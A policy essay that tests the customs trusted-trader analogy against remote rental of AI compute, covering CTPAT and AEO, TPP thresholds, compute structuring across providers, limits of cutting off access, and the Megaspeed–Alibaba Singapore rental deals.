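# Where the trusted-shipper analogy breaks down for remote compute access

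## Trusted-shipper programs and the case for copying them

In a trusted-shipper program, a government vets a company in advance and then inspects its cargo less, or clears it faster, than it would an unvetted company's. Customs agencies run the best-known versions, called trusted-trader programs, and aviation security agencies run others. The members are businesses that handle goods on the way to a border, such as manufacturers, truckers, importers and port operators.

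Writers on AI policy have lately taken up a similar idea. Training an advanced AI model takes large numbers of specialized chips, and many developers rent time on them from compute providers, companies that run data centers. The United States restricts exports of these chips, and its officials also want to know who uses them remotely. One option is to vet large customers thoroughly at the start, recheck them every few years and otherwise leave them mostly alone. Whether that would work depends on how closely renting computing power resembles shipping goods.

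### What each side gives

The simplest of these programs is the known-shipper scheme in US air cargo, which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees. An airline or freight forwarder vets its client and, under the rules that TSA (2024) describes, enters the client in a government database, the Known Shipper Management System. The shipper may then send freight on passenger planes as well as cargo-only ones. This brings special rates and better routes, according to UPS's *Known Shipper*. TSA publishes no list of requirements and judges applicants case by case. A known shipper's freight must still be screened. A 2007 statute requires all cargo on passenger aircraft to go through screening comparable to that for checked baggage, according to TSA's *Cargo Programs*.

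The Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started in November 2001, is more elaborate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed CTPAT in *Supply Chain Security* (2026) and reported almost 11,000 member companies. By the program's own count, members accounted for over 51 percent of US cargo imports by value in fiscal year 2023.

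A company that wants to join sends CBP evidence that it meets minimum security criteria, which cover areas such as staff screening, fences, badges, computer security and the control of container seals. It submits this evidence in what CBP's Federal Register notice calls a security profile, which should include plans for closing gaps. If the profile satisfies CBP's specialists, the company enters at Tier 1, with conditional benefits. A CBP team then validates the profile by comparing it with what the company actually does. The team may visit sites abroad, including those of the company's suppliers, and J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, notes that CBP can withhold benefits until the company fixes any problems the team found. A company that passes moves to Tier 2, and one that exceeds the criteria moves to Tier 3. CBP later revalidates members and can suspend or remove any whose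 security falls short.

Members benefit mostly through the risk score that CBP's Automated Targeting System gives every arriving shipment. CBP may lower the score as a member's tier rises, and a lower score generally makes an inspection less likely. Members also get faster lanes at seaports and land crossings.

The European Union's counterpart is Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) status. Applicants submit a self-assessment questionnaire (listed in the European Commission's *AEO legislation and management instruments*) and must show a clean record on customs and tax law, proper record keeping and solvency. The Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme* describes two authorizations, and a company may hold both. One is for simplified customs procedures and requires professional competence. The other is for security and safety and requires adequate security measures. Holders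 face fewer physical and documentary controls. When customs officers do select a holder's shipment for a check, they give it priority and often notify the holder in advance. Once one member state grants the status, all the others recognize it, and the granting authority can suspend or revoke it. According to Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, AEO status lowers the holder's risk rating by an amount that depends on its role in the supply chain. Customs still assesses the risk of each transaction, using that rating as one input.

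As a made-up example, suppose inspectors face 1,000 containers and have time to open 50. If they treat all shippers alike, each container has a 5 percent chance of being opened. Now suppose half the containers belong to members, and inspectors open only 2 percent of those. They spend 10 inspections on members and have 40 left for the other 500 containers, a rate of 8 percent. The same staff can then focus on the companies it knows least about. This helps only if members' containers are in fact safer, and it also means that a smuggler who gets contraband into a member's container faces a 2 percent chance of inspection instead of 5 percent.

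GAO's figures weakly suggest that CTPAT members are safer than other companies. In fiscal years 2020 through 2024, 480 members were involved in roughly 2,200 security incidents, about 1 percent of all those in the cargo supply chain. But 81 percent of all incidents involved express consignment carriers, which deliver door to door, so the comparison with ordinary importers is rough. CBP's log also left out incidents that its field offices found or that members reported themselves. Members may also look safer because careful companies are the ones that apply.

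### One container, from packing to port

Suppose an American importer with CTPAT status ships a container of office chairs from a factory in Vietnam to Los Angeles. The factory cannot get CTPAT status itself, because the program accepts foreign manufacturers only from Canada and Mexico. CBP therefore knows the factory mainly through the importer, which must keep a written process for screening and monitoring its business partners. A validation team might have visited the factory, but it might equally have visited another supplier instead.

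Before packing, somebody follows written procedures to inspect the empty container for tampering and pests. The workers then load the chairs, close the doors and fix a high-security seal. Written rules also cover who issues seals and who controls them along the way. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the doors since packing, but it doesn't show what the packers put in.

A truck takes the container to the port, a terminal operator stores it, and a ship's crew takes it aboard. GAO points out that each handover creates an opportunity for a security breach. The criteria try to reduce this risk with barriers around storage yards, checks on employees and, for ships on high-risk routes, outside audits at least five times a year. They apply to companies that have joined or that a member has agreed to answer for, so the weak security may be at a trucking firm that CBP knows very little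 about.

CBP's targeting system uses advance cargo data to score each container's risk, and the importer's tier lowers the score. If other facts raise it, officers stationed at foreign ports can screen the container before loading. PolicyRisk, a reference site on US regulation, describes this screening as one part of a system that handles about 11 million seaborne containers a year. When the container of chairs reaches Los Angeles, it may go through an expedited lane, but an officer can still pull it aside, cut the seal and look inside.

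So the vetting covers companies and their routines, and the seal covers the time between packing and arrival. Someone has to open or scan a particular container to know what it holds. This happens less often when the importer is in good standing, but it can still happen.

### Renting a computer

The relevant kind of rental is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring to a proposed US rule, defines it as a service that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which the customer can run software of its choice.

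Suppose a drug company wants to train a model on its laboratory data. Its lawyers sign a contract with a compute provider, which opens an account in the company's name. The company's engineers receive credentials, such as a password, digital key or physical token, which prove to the provider that a request comes from that account. An engineer in another country logs in, asks for a thousand chips, loads software and data, and starts the job, or workload. No one at the provider has to meet the engineer. In its proposed rule, the Department of Commerce defines the customer as whoever contracts with the provider to create or maintain an account, and a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. The customer is therefore a party to a contract, and may not be the end user, the person or program that uses the machines.

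*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on the fact that compute providers bill by the chip-hour, and anyone can convert chip-hours into a total number of computing operations. If a drug company ran 1,000 chips for 30 days, it used 720,000 chip-hours. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, the job took no more than 720,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 operations, or about 2.6 × 10^24. The provider can therefore calculate the maximum size of the job without reading the customer's code, but it can't tell from that number whether the job was for a model of protein folding or a model for writing malicious software.

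Governments have two reasons for wanting to know who is behind such accounts. One is export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company that cannot buy the chips may be able to rent them. When Egan and Heim wrote, US providers were not required to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, has since issued an interim final rule on part of this problem. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026 and, according to BIS (2026), aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

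The other reason is safety. The most capable models have generally needed the most computing power to train, so a list of the largest users roughly identifies the organizations whose models might help someone mount a cyberattack or design a biological weapon. A government needs to know who develops such models before it can test them or hold the developers to commitments.

### The appeal of approving large customers in advance

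Trusted-shipper programs appeal to regulators who have too few inspectors, as customs agencies did in 2001. CTPAT had 157 staff in July 2025, or one for about every 70 members. BIS is worse off. Kit Conklin reports in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era of "trusted trade"* that BIS had a single export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, and that its traditional checks on how buyers use controlled goods have covered less than 1 percent of those goods. An agency with so few staff cannot examine every computing job, but it could perhaps examine every organization that rents at the scale needed for the most advanced models, because a high enough threshold excludes most customers. Egan and Heim want a threshold for this purpose, though their scheme calls for continuing records and reports as well as an initial check.

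Providers have their own reasons to favor vetting customers when they sign a contract. It fits how providers already sell to large organizations, with lawyers, credit checks and account managers, and it gives customers a date after which they can count on access. It also spares providers from looking inside workloads, which a drug company with unpublished compounds or a rival AI developer would resist. Inspecting a shipping container delays it by hours or days, but a provider that inspected its customers' jobs could lose those customers.

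### Who has drawn the comparison

Conklin's article comes closest to naming the idea, which it calls "trusted trade". It starts from an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 high-performance AI chips into China in 2024, and it supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025. As the article describes the bill, exported chips would carry a way to verify their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS if a chip turned up outside its authorized destination. Companies that comply could go on selling abroad at scale, much as trusted traders get speed in return for openness, and enforcement would concentrate on violators.

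The resemblance has limits. The article names no customs program as its model, and its proposal would verify where a chip is. Conklin grants that location alone cannot show what a chip is for, and wants it combined with continuous monitoring and information about ownership, leadership, operational behavior and the strength of cloud access controls at the data center. One short paragraph on remote customers suggests that BIS also use screening and end-use checks to monitor which foreign companies use the tracked chips' computing power. It does not suggest fewer later checks for companies that pass the screening. If anything, Conklin's "trusted trade" would involve more monitoring after the sale than CTPAT does.

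A second think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is more skeptical of tracking chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends voluntary verification of end users, which would let "trusted firms" obtain US technology on streamlined terms while the government reserved penalties for persistent offenders. For the cloud, it proposes a different model, in which providers would verify their customers as banks do and also monitor high-risk workloads. It adds that such rules need not be a heavy burden on "trusted users", a phrase that appears to extend the customs idea to rented computing. The article does not say how a user would earn or lose that label.

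The proposal that borrows most from customs practice is entirely about getting physical chips to the right address. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, also for CSIS, Harithas proposes certified chip distributors and preapproved logistics companies. The full text, which The Republic of Agora (2024) republished, reads much like a CTPAT manual. Logistics companies would show a five-year record, background checks on staff and sound finances. Those that submitted to BIS audits after the first year would qualify for "green-lane" customs treatment. Refresher workshops would take place at least annually, and sellers who neglected their customer checks could lose certification.

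Actual rules have gone a step further than this. Under the US Data Center Validated End User program, a pre-approved facility can receive chips without a license for each shipment, but that status does not extend to the organizations that rent from it. BIS has also said that its November 2026 rule brings remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipment, so the comparison between using a chip and receiving one now has official backing. Proposals aimed directly at cloud customers, including Egan and Heim's, borrow know-your-customer checks from banking.

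The comparison is therefore well developed for chips and data centers, but thin for the people who log in. None of these works proposes an equivalent of CTPAT status for cloud customers. The version that treats the customer as the importer has to be pieced together, and it is worth stating fairly because an understaffed regulator could naturally arrive at it.

### The argument in four premises

Customs agencies vet a company, recheck it periodically and inspect its goods less in between. The argument for copying this approach is that a government or a compute provider could do the same with a large customer, with similar savings and tolerable risk. This argument depends on four assumptions.

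1. The party vetted is the party that acts. Trusted-trader programs take some care over this. The UK government's *Authorised Economic Operator Benefits*, for instance, makes clear that a customs agent's status does not extend to the agent's clients, who must apply for themselves. In rented computing, the premise means that the organization whose papers the provider checked is also the one whose staff and programs run the workloads.

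2. What the authority approved stays as described. A seal preserves the contents of a box for the length of a voyage, and revalidation catches a company whose habits have slipped. Customs practice is looser here than it looks on paper: GAO found that CBP first updated CTPAT's minimum criteria in 2020, nineteen years after writing them, although the law now calls for a review every year. For computing, the premise requires that the job running in the tenth month still match the description in the application.

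3. Someone can check the contents before harm is done. The chairs spend weeks at sea and then sit in a port, where an officer can open the container before anyone collects it. Lighter inspection is tolerable partly because this option never goes away. A compute provider would need some comparable moment at which it, or a regulator, could tell a forbidden workload from a permitted one and stop it.

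4. The authority can withdraw status in time to matter. On this point rented computing seems at first to have the advantage, because, as Egan and Heim stress, nobody can recall an exported chip, while a provider can cut off access at any stage. But the ability to act quickly is only part of it. In September 2021 officers seized prescription medication in a case that involved a CTPAT air carrier, and program staff recorded, without explanation, that they would not analyze the incident. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it the following April, and 76 further incidents followed by the end of that September, one of them on the day of reinstatement. CBP had the power to suspend the carrier throughout. What took two years was the decision to use it.

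## How rented compute differs from a shipment

A shipment, such as the container of office chairs, has fixed contents, changes hands at known points and ends when the importer unloads it. An officer who opens the container in Vietnam, at sea or in Los Angeles should find the same chairs, so one thorough inspection is enough for the whole trip.

Rented compute is a service that a provider supplies for as long as the contract runs. The customer decides hour by hour what to run. A drug company might train a protein model on Monday, use it on Tuesday and leave the machines idle on Wednesday, all under one contract. Nobody can inspect what the company will run on the day the rental begins, because most of it doesn't exist yet.

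### Duration, content and possession

Rented compute differs from a shipment in three ways. A rental can go on for years, its content can change after approval, and the provider keeps possession of the machines throughout.

Any of these can occur without the others. A hospital might rent 50 chips for three years and run the same scan-reading program throughout, while another customer might rent 5,000 chips for a weekend and switch jobs twice. A yearly recheck would work well enough for the hospital, but the weekend rental would end long before one took place. Possession also varies independently, as a comparison with chips sold abroad shows.

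| | Office chairs in a container | AI chips sold abroad | AI chips rented remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the arrangement lasts | Weeks, until delivery | The working life of the chip | As long as the contract runs |
| Whether the use can change after approval | Hardly: chairs remain chairs | Yes, as the owner chooses | Yes, as the customer chooses |
| Who holds the goods afterwards | The importer | The buyer | The provider |

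Chips sold abroad leave the seller's hands, as the chairs do, but their use can change at any time, as it can with rented chips.

A rental is harder to supervise than a shipment because it continues over time and the customer can change what they run, but the provider's possession of the hardware makes supervision easier. Much of the disagreement about cloud controls is about how far that possession makes up for the added difficulty.

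### Capacity and computation

A limit on how many operations a customer's chips can perform each second doesn't limit how many they perform in total, because the customer can run them for longer. Egan and Heim distinguish the two and define their threshold by the total, while US export rules mostly use the rate.

The export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 16 Nvidia H100 chips at 15.84 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. Each chip therefore performs up to 990 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 of these chips.

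Chips that train a model together rarely reach their peak speed, partly because they spend time waiting for data from one another. A reasonable allowance is 40 percent of the peak, the figure that Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, use for their own estimate. (This is a comment to the Commerce Department by the same two people who wrote the know-your-customer proposal.) The sum is then:

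758 chips × 990 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

This comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 operations over 90 days and about 9.5 × 10^24 over a year. The customer has the same 758 chips throughout and never exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

Rahman gives figures for well-known models for comparison. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which 758 chips could perform in a little over four months. The same chips would pass 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models, in just under 13 months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, or roughly two years and seven years on these chips. The cap therefore keeps a customer well behind the leading developers, and few would wait seven years for a model, but it doesn't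 limit the total computation a customer can do over time.

Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a customer can also double its speed on the same hardware, without adding any TPP, by switching its software from 16-bit to 8-bit operations. Rahman lists the same 16 chips at 31.68 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of peak speed, as before, 758 such chips would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in a year, close to the GPT-4 estimate.

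Rules for physical chips can be based on total deliveries. Under one exception in a 2025 US rule, since rescinded, buyers had to notify BIS whenever they reached the maximum TPP allowed for the calendar year, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. An official could check that total against shipping records. But the total only measures the capacity delivered, and tracking how much computing a customer has done requires continuous metering.

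Cloud providers already track each customer's compute use through chip-hour bills. Egan and Heim point out that a customer's total often isn't fixed at signing, because it can buy more time later. They suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of a government-set threshold, and ending access if a customer reaches 100 percent without having passed the identity checks. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, the customer with 758 chips would start at zero when it signed, trigger the first warning after about 193 days, and trigger the second after about 309.

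The meter reading also overestimates the compute used in the final training run, because developers run experiments and restart failed jobs. Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times what the final run needs. A regulator that relied on the meter alone would therefore question some customers who were far from training a model of concern, which seems tolerable if the only consequence is a phone call.

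### Dividing use among providers

Each provider's meter, however, counts only operations on that provider's machines. A customer that needs 2 × 10^25 operations could buy a fifth of them, 4 × 10^24, from each of five companies. Under a threshold of 10^25, the customer would reach only 40 percent of the threshold at each company, too low for even the first warning, while buying twice the threshold in total.

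*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run among providers to the way money launderers break up transactions to stay below the amount that banks must report. Writers on the subject call it compute structuring. Smugglers also divide their cargo, but a smuggler who spreads 100 rifles over ten containers has put illegal goods in all ten, and an officer who opens any of them will find evidence of the crime. A fifth of a training run may be lawful by itself, so a provider might find nothing to object to even if it inspected its share as closely as a customs officer would.

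*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes two ways a customer can divide a training job among providers. The customer can train the model partway with one provider, then continue from the partly trained version with the next. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and affordable method, since the technical work barely changes. The customer can also train copies of the model at several providers at once and periodically combine what the copies have learned.

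Until recently the parallel method was impractical for large models, because the copies had to exchange data almost constantly over very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer training methods have cut that traffic, often by a factor of 500. It cites INTELLECT-1, a model that contributors trained over the internet on machines that synchronized once every 38 minutes.

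It is uncertain how far training a model across many sites at once can scale. Rahman simulated such training and found that many sites, each below every proposed limit on unregistered hardware, could together exceed every existing or proposed training threshold, though the training would be considerably more expensive and less efficient. But the largest published run of the kind Rahman models used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total, so the results for larger runs are extrapolations. Splitting a job into parts that run one after another doesn't depend on multi-site training working at a larger scale.

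According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Dividing a job among providers undermines the first condition, even when each provider follows all the rules.

Seferis and Fist still think regulators could probably catch secret training. In their scheme, providers verify their customers' identities, record basic measurements of each job, such as its operations and network traffic, and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. They don't expect this to make secret training impossible. They assume a developer wants a finished model within about 18 months, and would consider the scheme a success if it stretched that to three years or more, by which time the field would have moved on.

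Their scheme depends on the reporting, which they say only partly exists. It also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model. They add that the precise number is unimportant, but a customer can divide its job among several smaller providers that each host a piece. There are more of these providers, in more countries, so a central body would have more of them to sign up. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that each provider must also be able to recognize training on its own machines. Otherwise, the reports will be wrong even before anyone combines them.

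Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may also restrict what compute providers can share about customers, because the providers compete with one another. One way around this is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. Egan and Heim would use it only for customers near the threshold, to check whether any of them also rented heavily elsewhere. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that well-designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but a customer list is more commercially sensitive than a list of threats.

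*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. He may be right about privately owned machines scattered over many small sites. For commercial rentals the claim seems too strong, since providers already keep bills that show who used how much. But no one adds those bills together while the job is still running. Even if all five providers checked the customer flawlessly at the start, their checks wouldn't supply that running total.

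### The case that rented chips are easier to control

The differences so far count against rented compute, but Heim and Egan argue that the government has more control over a rented chip than over an exported one. Their comment, written in December 2023 when some in Congress wanted to ban Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, advises against a blanket ban for that reason.

The exporter of a physical chip controls which country it goes to first, but not where a buyer may send it next. The exporter's control over who uses the chip ends at the sale, and it has no control over what they use it for. A cloud provider can refuse customers from a given country, check who its users are, see how much computing they do, and cut off their access.

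A hypothetical case shows how much that power matters. Suppose BIS learns on 1 April that a front company has been using 758 H100s since 1 January. If the company bought the chips and moved them to China, BIS can punish the seller, but the chips will keep running and will have done about 9.5 × 10^24 operations by the end of the year. If the company rented them, the provider can stop the job that afternoon, after about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. Stopping the job prevents about three-quarters of the year's computing, and customs has no equivalent for goods that have already left the port.

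Heim and Egan also argue that the biggest users are easy to notice. At the prices of the time, a run of 10^26 operations would have needed 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. Anyone who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. By that standard, even the customer with 758 chips would have had to negotiate, and it would have paid about $33 million for a year at Heim and Egan's price of $5 per chip-hour.

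They are right about the narrow comparison with exported chips. But their case depends on the provider continuing to check customers after approving them. They say that a provider can control which countries have access if it checks its end users sufficiently. Their entry for control over users calls for "continuous verification of users' identity and credentials". They use the volume of computing as a rough indication of its purpose, and concede that a provider will often struggle to verify what a customer says it is doing. A provider that vetted a customer once and didn't check again for two years could still cut off its access, but would have little chance of learning that it should.

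The comment therefore supports supervised rental over selling chips, but it doesn't support lighter checks for approved customers. It also acknowledges the risk that customers will move to countries with fewer rules, or that American providers will shift ownership of their foreign data centers to avoid the rules.

### What a cut-off cannot undo

Cutting off a customer's access to rented compute stops future use. The usefulness of a cut-off depends on what the customer has already done and on whether the provider wants to act.

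A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion of them, and at two bytes each the file takes up 810 gigabytes. A customer could download it in under two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and closing the customer's account after that would not affect its copy. Cutting off a customer partway through a run may not stop the training for good either. Developers regularly save their progress in case a machine fails, and a customer that keeps those saved copies elsewhere can resume with another provider, as it would if it had planned to split the job between providers in sequence.

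The provider keeps some leverage at that point. Kryś and colleagues argue that running a model at scale takes specialized machines even when its weights are public, and that these machines mostly sit in large data centers and cost more than most people can pay. A company that wanted to serve millions of users with a downloaded model would have to go back to some provider, giving a regulator a second chance to stop it. But a small group with a private purpose would not need to. By Rahman's figures, 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than enough to hold Llama 3.1-405B.

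US export law briefly had a category for such files. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The agency never enforced that framework, and its November 2026 rule removed the classification for weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. The new rule covers the chips that a data center uses to train a model for a Chinese company, but US export law no longer has a dedicated control on the resulting model's weights.

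An attack leaves even less to recover. Someone who rents 100 H100s for an hour to run an existing model against a hospital's network performs about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, around one seventy-thousandth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so a meter set to detect the training of large models would not register it. The provider might close the account an hour later and prevent an attack on another hospital, but the first has already lost its data. Egan and Heim accept this limit. They say some models that need little computing already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm the government with reports about harmless customers.

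The third problem is that the provider may not want to act. Only the provider can cut off access directly, and it loses revenue when it does. Egan and Heim ask how a regulator would notice deliberate non-compliance when the provider knows so much more about its own machines. They look to banking, where US banks became subject to reporting requirements in 1972, but regulators did not enforce them for more than a decade and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Fines and rewards for whistleblowers might have a similar effect on an American cloud company.

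They would have less effect on a foreign one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, does require a data center abroad to have a license if it begins to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies after its chips have arrived. Centers that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and stricter licensing of their own.

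Most of these penalties work by threatening future trade, including the next delivery of chips. A provider that hopes to keep growing has much more to lose from them than one that was set up to serve a single customer and already has all the chips it needs. The second provider's machines are rented on paper, but for the US government's purposes they are no different from machines that were sold, and they have all the weaknesses that Heim and Egan list for exported chips. Heim and Egan mention a possible solution in a footnote, which is that mechanisms built into the chips could limit who uses them and for what without relying on the provider, but these were still being researched when they wrote.

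## Shared accounts, resale and front companies

The case for a trusted-shipper program for computing assumes that the vetted customer is the one using the account. This is false whenever a customer lets somebody else use its account. The customer may have an ordinary reason for doing so, or it may be a front company that exists only to get somebody else past the provider's checks. In both cases the customer consents, unlike when a password is stolen.

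### Four kinds of borrowed access

| Customer | Whom the provider vets | Who uses the chips | Does anyone break a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | The university | Students, staff, visitors and outside collaborators | Usually not |
| Subsidiary working for its parent | The subsidiary | The parent's engineers, or the subsidiary's on its behalf | Only if the rule looks at the parent |
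| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller's customers, and perhaps theirs | Usually not |
| Front company | The front company | Whoever is behind it | Usually, since it lied to get the account |

Suppose a laboratory has 40 members, and a quarter of them leave and are replaced each year. After three years only about 17 of the original 40 remain, but the university is still the customer and everything in the provider's file on it is still true. The university can close the accounts of people who leave if each member has a separate login, but if they all share one key, it may be impossible to tell who started a particular job.

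A new member of the laboratory can bring an entirely different computing job. Trusted-trader programs cope with staff turnover at factories because a new worker on the chair line packs the same chairs as the old one, and an officer can open the box if in doubt.

A reseller buys computing in bulk and rents it out in smaller amounts, often to customers the provider has no sales staff to reach. The provider may know the reseller well but know nothing about the reseller's customers.

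A subsidiary and a front company can look alike in a company register, since both may be young, small and dependent on one source of money. But a subsidiary will normally name its parent correctly if a provider asks, and the rules then determine whether the parent affects its access. A front company has to hide who it works for, so of the four it is probably the most careful to keep its paperwork in order.

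### Alibaba's deals through Singapore

The best-documented arrangements for a Chinese company to rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia involve Megaspeed, a Singapore data center operator. Its customers included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba. Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They recorded US$13.3 billion in deals, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That total overstates Megaspeed's business because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, according to Reuters' list of the largest entries, published in The Straits Times as *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

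The main entries for Apex were these:

| Entry | Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly computing services, late 2024 | Not given | US$14 million to US$16 million each |
| Amendment, March 2025 | 615 computing modules | US$2.12 billion, as a refundable deposit |
| Amendment, March 2025 | 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips | US$1.52 billion |
| Computing agreement | 2,248 modules | US$445 million |
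| Project in Indonesia | 625 systems | About US$340 million |
| Supplement, for delivery by 28 February 2026 | 44,820 petaflops | US$1.1 billion |

The two amendments extend an agreement that runs until March 2028. The agreement lets Apex use chips in overseas data centers without buying them.

Some of these entries seem to describe machines that appear elsewhere in the records. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips, the same as the number of modules in Apex's US$445 million agreement. It also ordered 249 of Nvidia's GB300 modules. The 44,820 petaflops in Apex's supplement (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) equal exactly 180 for each of those modules. If these matches are not coincidental, Speedmatrix was to own the machines and Apex was to rent their use.

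The records also include about US$300 million in cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian companies. The group had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Someone who checked any one of these companies might find a valid contract with another and still not learn who would use the chips.

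Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who ultimately used the equipment, or whether Chinese companies logged in remotely. The obvious guess is that the users were Alibaba's own engineers, but Apex could also have been buying for Alibaba's customers, since Alibaba sells cloud services. A provider that vets Apex only once, on paper, would have less information than Reuters did.

### The suspicion that chips went to China

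US officials suspect Megaspeed of diversion, which means sending chips on to a place or user that US rules forbid, usually by shipping them to China. With remote rental, the chips stay in Malaysia or Indonesia and only data and results cross the border. Diversion and remote rental require different evidence, but news reports about Megaspeed often conflate them.

Megaspeed was founded in 2023. According to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today, Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. A company that new has no record to check, and Harithas's proposal for certifying chip logistics companies would have required a five-year record.

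The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, US and Singaporean officers also checked Megaspeed in person and interviewed its then head, Alice Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Speedmatrix's order for the 249 GB300 modules, worth US$804 million, is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to the group. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington blacklisted in 2023. Reuters could not confirm delivery, but the order suggests that one seller's refusal achieves little when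 a buyer can turn to another. Nvidia now says it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate. His letter (Cotton, 2025) described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data center where US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. The letter relies on a New York Times investigation, so it isn't independent evidence. That month, Straits Times reporters Cheong and Lim (2025) did their own reporting for *The Megaspeed Mystery*. They traced the address of a company belonging to Megaspeed's Singaporean owner to a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of the company.

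These details fit a front company, but other evidence points to a real business. The records Reuters saw include a US$897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of data center capacity over seven years, which seems a lot to arrange for a company that exists only on paper. Megaspeed might also be a working data center company that somebody else quietly controls.

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The police also looked into who controlled Megaspeed. In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence of any offense by Huang, but they judged that she had knowingly played down her role in the company. They issued a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

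On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of organizations that need a license to receive US goods and are normally refused one. The department cited a significant risk of diversion to "unauthorized end uses or end users". That wording could cover chips that never leave Malaysia but are used by an unauthorized person. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not state that any diversion had occurred. The Justice Department is still leading a criminal investigation. Bloomberg reported on 28 November that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center with links to Huang. By contrast, none of the records that Reuters reviewed show hardware arriving in China.

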